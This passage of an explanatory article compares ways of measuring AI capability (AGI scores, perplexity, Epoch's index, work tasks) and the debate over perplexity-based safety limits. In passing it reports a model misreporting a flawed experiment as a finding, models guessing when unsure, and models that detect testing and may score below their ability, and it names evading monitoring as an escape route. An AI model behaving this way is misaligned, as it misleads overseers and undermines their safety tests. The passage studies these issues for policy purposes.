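| Storing long-term memories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Unlike any score on Epoch's index, a total of 100 on this measure has a definite meaning, so it is the most natural measure of how far AI is from matching the breadth of human abilities. It can't track progress much beyond that point. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that solves famous open problems would get no extra marks for doing so.

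The total also hides the zero. GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories at all, and its strength in mathematics made up for this in the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* penalizes unevenness by using a whole family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a share of the maximum. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and the limit as $p$ approaches 0 is the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to weaknesses. The proposed score is the average of $M_p$ as $p$ runs from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, based on an earlier version of GPT-5's profile that added up to 58%.

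This rule is harsh because a zero on one ability makes $M_p$ zero for half the range of $p$, so a model that was perfect at the other nine could not reach 50%. The paper defends these low scores by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the similarity between 24% and 18% is weak evidence for the low scores. Deciding how much to penalize a gap is another choice of weighting.

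### Perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called *pretraining*. To test the result, they take text that the model has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ it gave to each of the $N$ tokens that actually came next. The *loss* and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^L$$

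A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens take very few bits to store.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to compress text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's own measurements on its private source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. It fell further to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose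 from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A developer can measure perplexity without a list of abilities to test, and before later training makes a model more capable. Lower perplexity might therefore be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test, but it doesn't identify them. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

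These measures show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch's index accelerated in 2024. OpenAI's perplexity measure hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Since early 2026 it has been falling about seven times faster than before (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Someone who followed only perplexity would have missed most of the progress that came from teaching models to reason at length.

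### Similar totals, different models

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee also gives separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would pick the model that scored lower in software engineering.

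A much broader benchmark gave a similar result for the next version. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. This choice is reasonable for an investor, but a civil servant would want a total that includes government work.

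Epoch AI compared its index with real work by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standard for an employee. This was still a failure, because a manager would have sent the work back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

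Hong (2026) reported on the successors in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard. The results cover only a few kinds of task at one research group, so they can't show which model is better at work in general. But they do show that two models can tie on dozens of benchmarks and still differ greatly at a job those benchmarks were not built to represent.

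An index can also hide what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis asked models factual questions and measured how often they guessed on the ones they could not answer correctly. In November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly, so both get 60 on a score that counts only correct answers. If the first guesses at a rate of 59%, it also gives about 24 wrong answers, and 72% of its answers are right, while a second with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers are right.

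In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do, and hide its floor, the easy things it can't be trusted to do. They therefore built 544 easy questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. They also checked whether models were right consistently, which lowered even the best models' scores by more than ten points.

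Two models with the same single-try score can differ widely in how many questions they get right every time. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions still scores 97% however often they are repeated, while one that fails a random 3% on each try gets only 86% of questions right five times out of five. The first model has a few fixed weaknesses that a user could learn to avoid, but the second might fail on any question. In Kelly and colleagues' test, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the failures were partly predictable.

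### The dispute over limits on AI

Pachocki wanted to use perplexity to track progress and, along with other measurements, to set "common limits". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure.

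Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing its figures, published Anthropic's, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But perplexity doesn't capture the effects of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how much this matters. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the reply.

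| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A safety limit needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). For example, a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

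The second objection is that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's loss without making the finished model less useful, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however capable the model is.

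Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four Anthropic models with similar later training, those with stronger pretraining did better in an automated check for misaligned behavior. Scores ran from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and one good reason for caution is that Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

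Even honestly reported perplexity figures are hard to compare across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. If one company's system treats a word as a single token and its model gives that token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. If another company's system splits the word into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of one half, the whole word is just as probable but the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any limit. Measuring every company's loss per character on the same hidden text would solve this problem.

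The missing reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. To estimate its effect, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights on Epoch's index from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best public models. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half. It might achieve less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. The slowdown could still be worthwhile, but capability would keep rising.

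### What a threshold needs from a measure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a single number to decide which models count as frontier models: the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The great advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it before training starts. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less computation than the threshold, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Better methods had made computation a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* had warned that some kinds of training yield far more capability per operation than others.

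A good threshold must therefore continue to track danger as methods change. It must also give a result early enough to act on, be hard for a developer to evade, and give the same result when an outsider repeats the measurement. The last condition matters most for a law, because a company can challenge the result in court. Companies in a voluntary agreement can revise a measure more easily, but each still has to trust its rivals' figures.

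Epoch's index satisfies some of these conditions better than perplexity does. It covers reinforcement learning, and Kaplan argues that a company could lower its score only by selling a worse product or by lying. But the index needs a fixed definition. Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's public index and 174.6 on Anthropic's internal version, so a limit of 170 would apply to it only on the internal version.

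Any average lets weak abilities offset a dangerous one. Suppose one model scores 9 on biological weapons, 2 on hacking and 2 on AI research, and another scores 5 on all three. If danger begins at 7, only the first is dangerous, but the second has the higher average. A profile would show the first model's high score, but someone would still have to set a rule for when to act on it.

The obvious rule is to act if any dangerous ability exceeds its own limit. This amounts to using the maximum instead of the average, and many companies' safety frameworks already work roughly this way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make biological weapons. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide how much skill in biology is equivalent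 to a given level of skill in hacking. It does require a limit for each ability, but people can set these limits by judging how much harm the ability would allow, without defining intelligence.

The maximum can still miss dangers that require several abilities at once. A model might need both skill at AI research and the ability to evade monitoring to escape human control, and either one alone might be harmless. A better rule would look at each dangerous scenario $s$, and compare each ability $x_i$ that it requires with the level $c_{is}$ at which it becomes sufficient:

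$$D = \max_s \; \min_{i \in s} \; (x_i - c_{is})$$

The minimum corresponds to the weakest link in a scenario, and the maximum corresponds to the scenario closest to being possible. The threshold is crossed when $D$ reaches zero. Testing a whole scenario checks for this directly. In one kind of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

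Such tests are slow and expensive, and running more of them produces more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A model might also score below its real ability if it detects that it is being tested. Above all, the rule covers only scenarios that someone has imagined, which is the best argument for also keeping a broad measure like perplexity or Epoch's index. A sudden improvement in either would be a reason to look for new dangers, although both measures are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

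Pachocki and Kaplan are closer to this arrangement than their dispute suggests. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to combine loss with an index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. No threshold can work without such access, because outsiders can't otherwise test the strongest models. In November Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's internal index, 6.9 points above its best released model.
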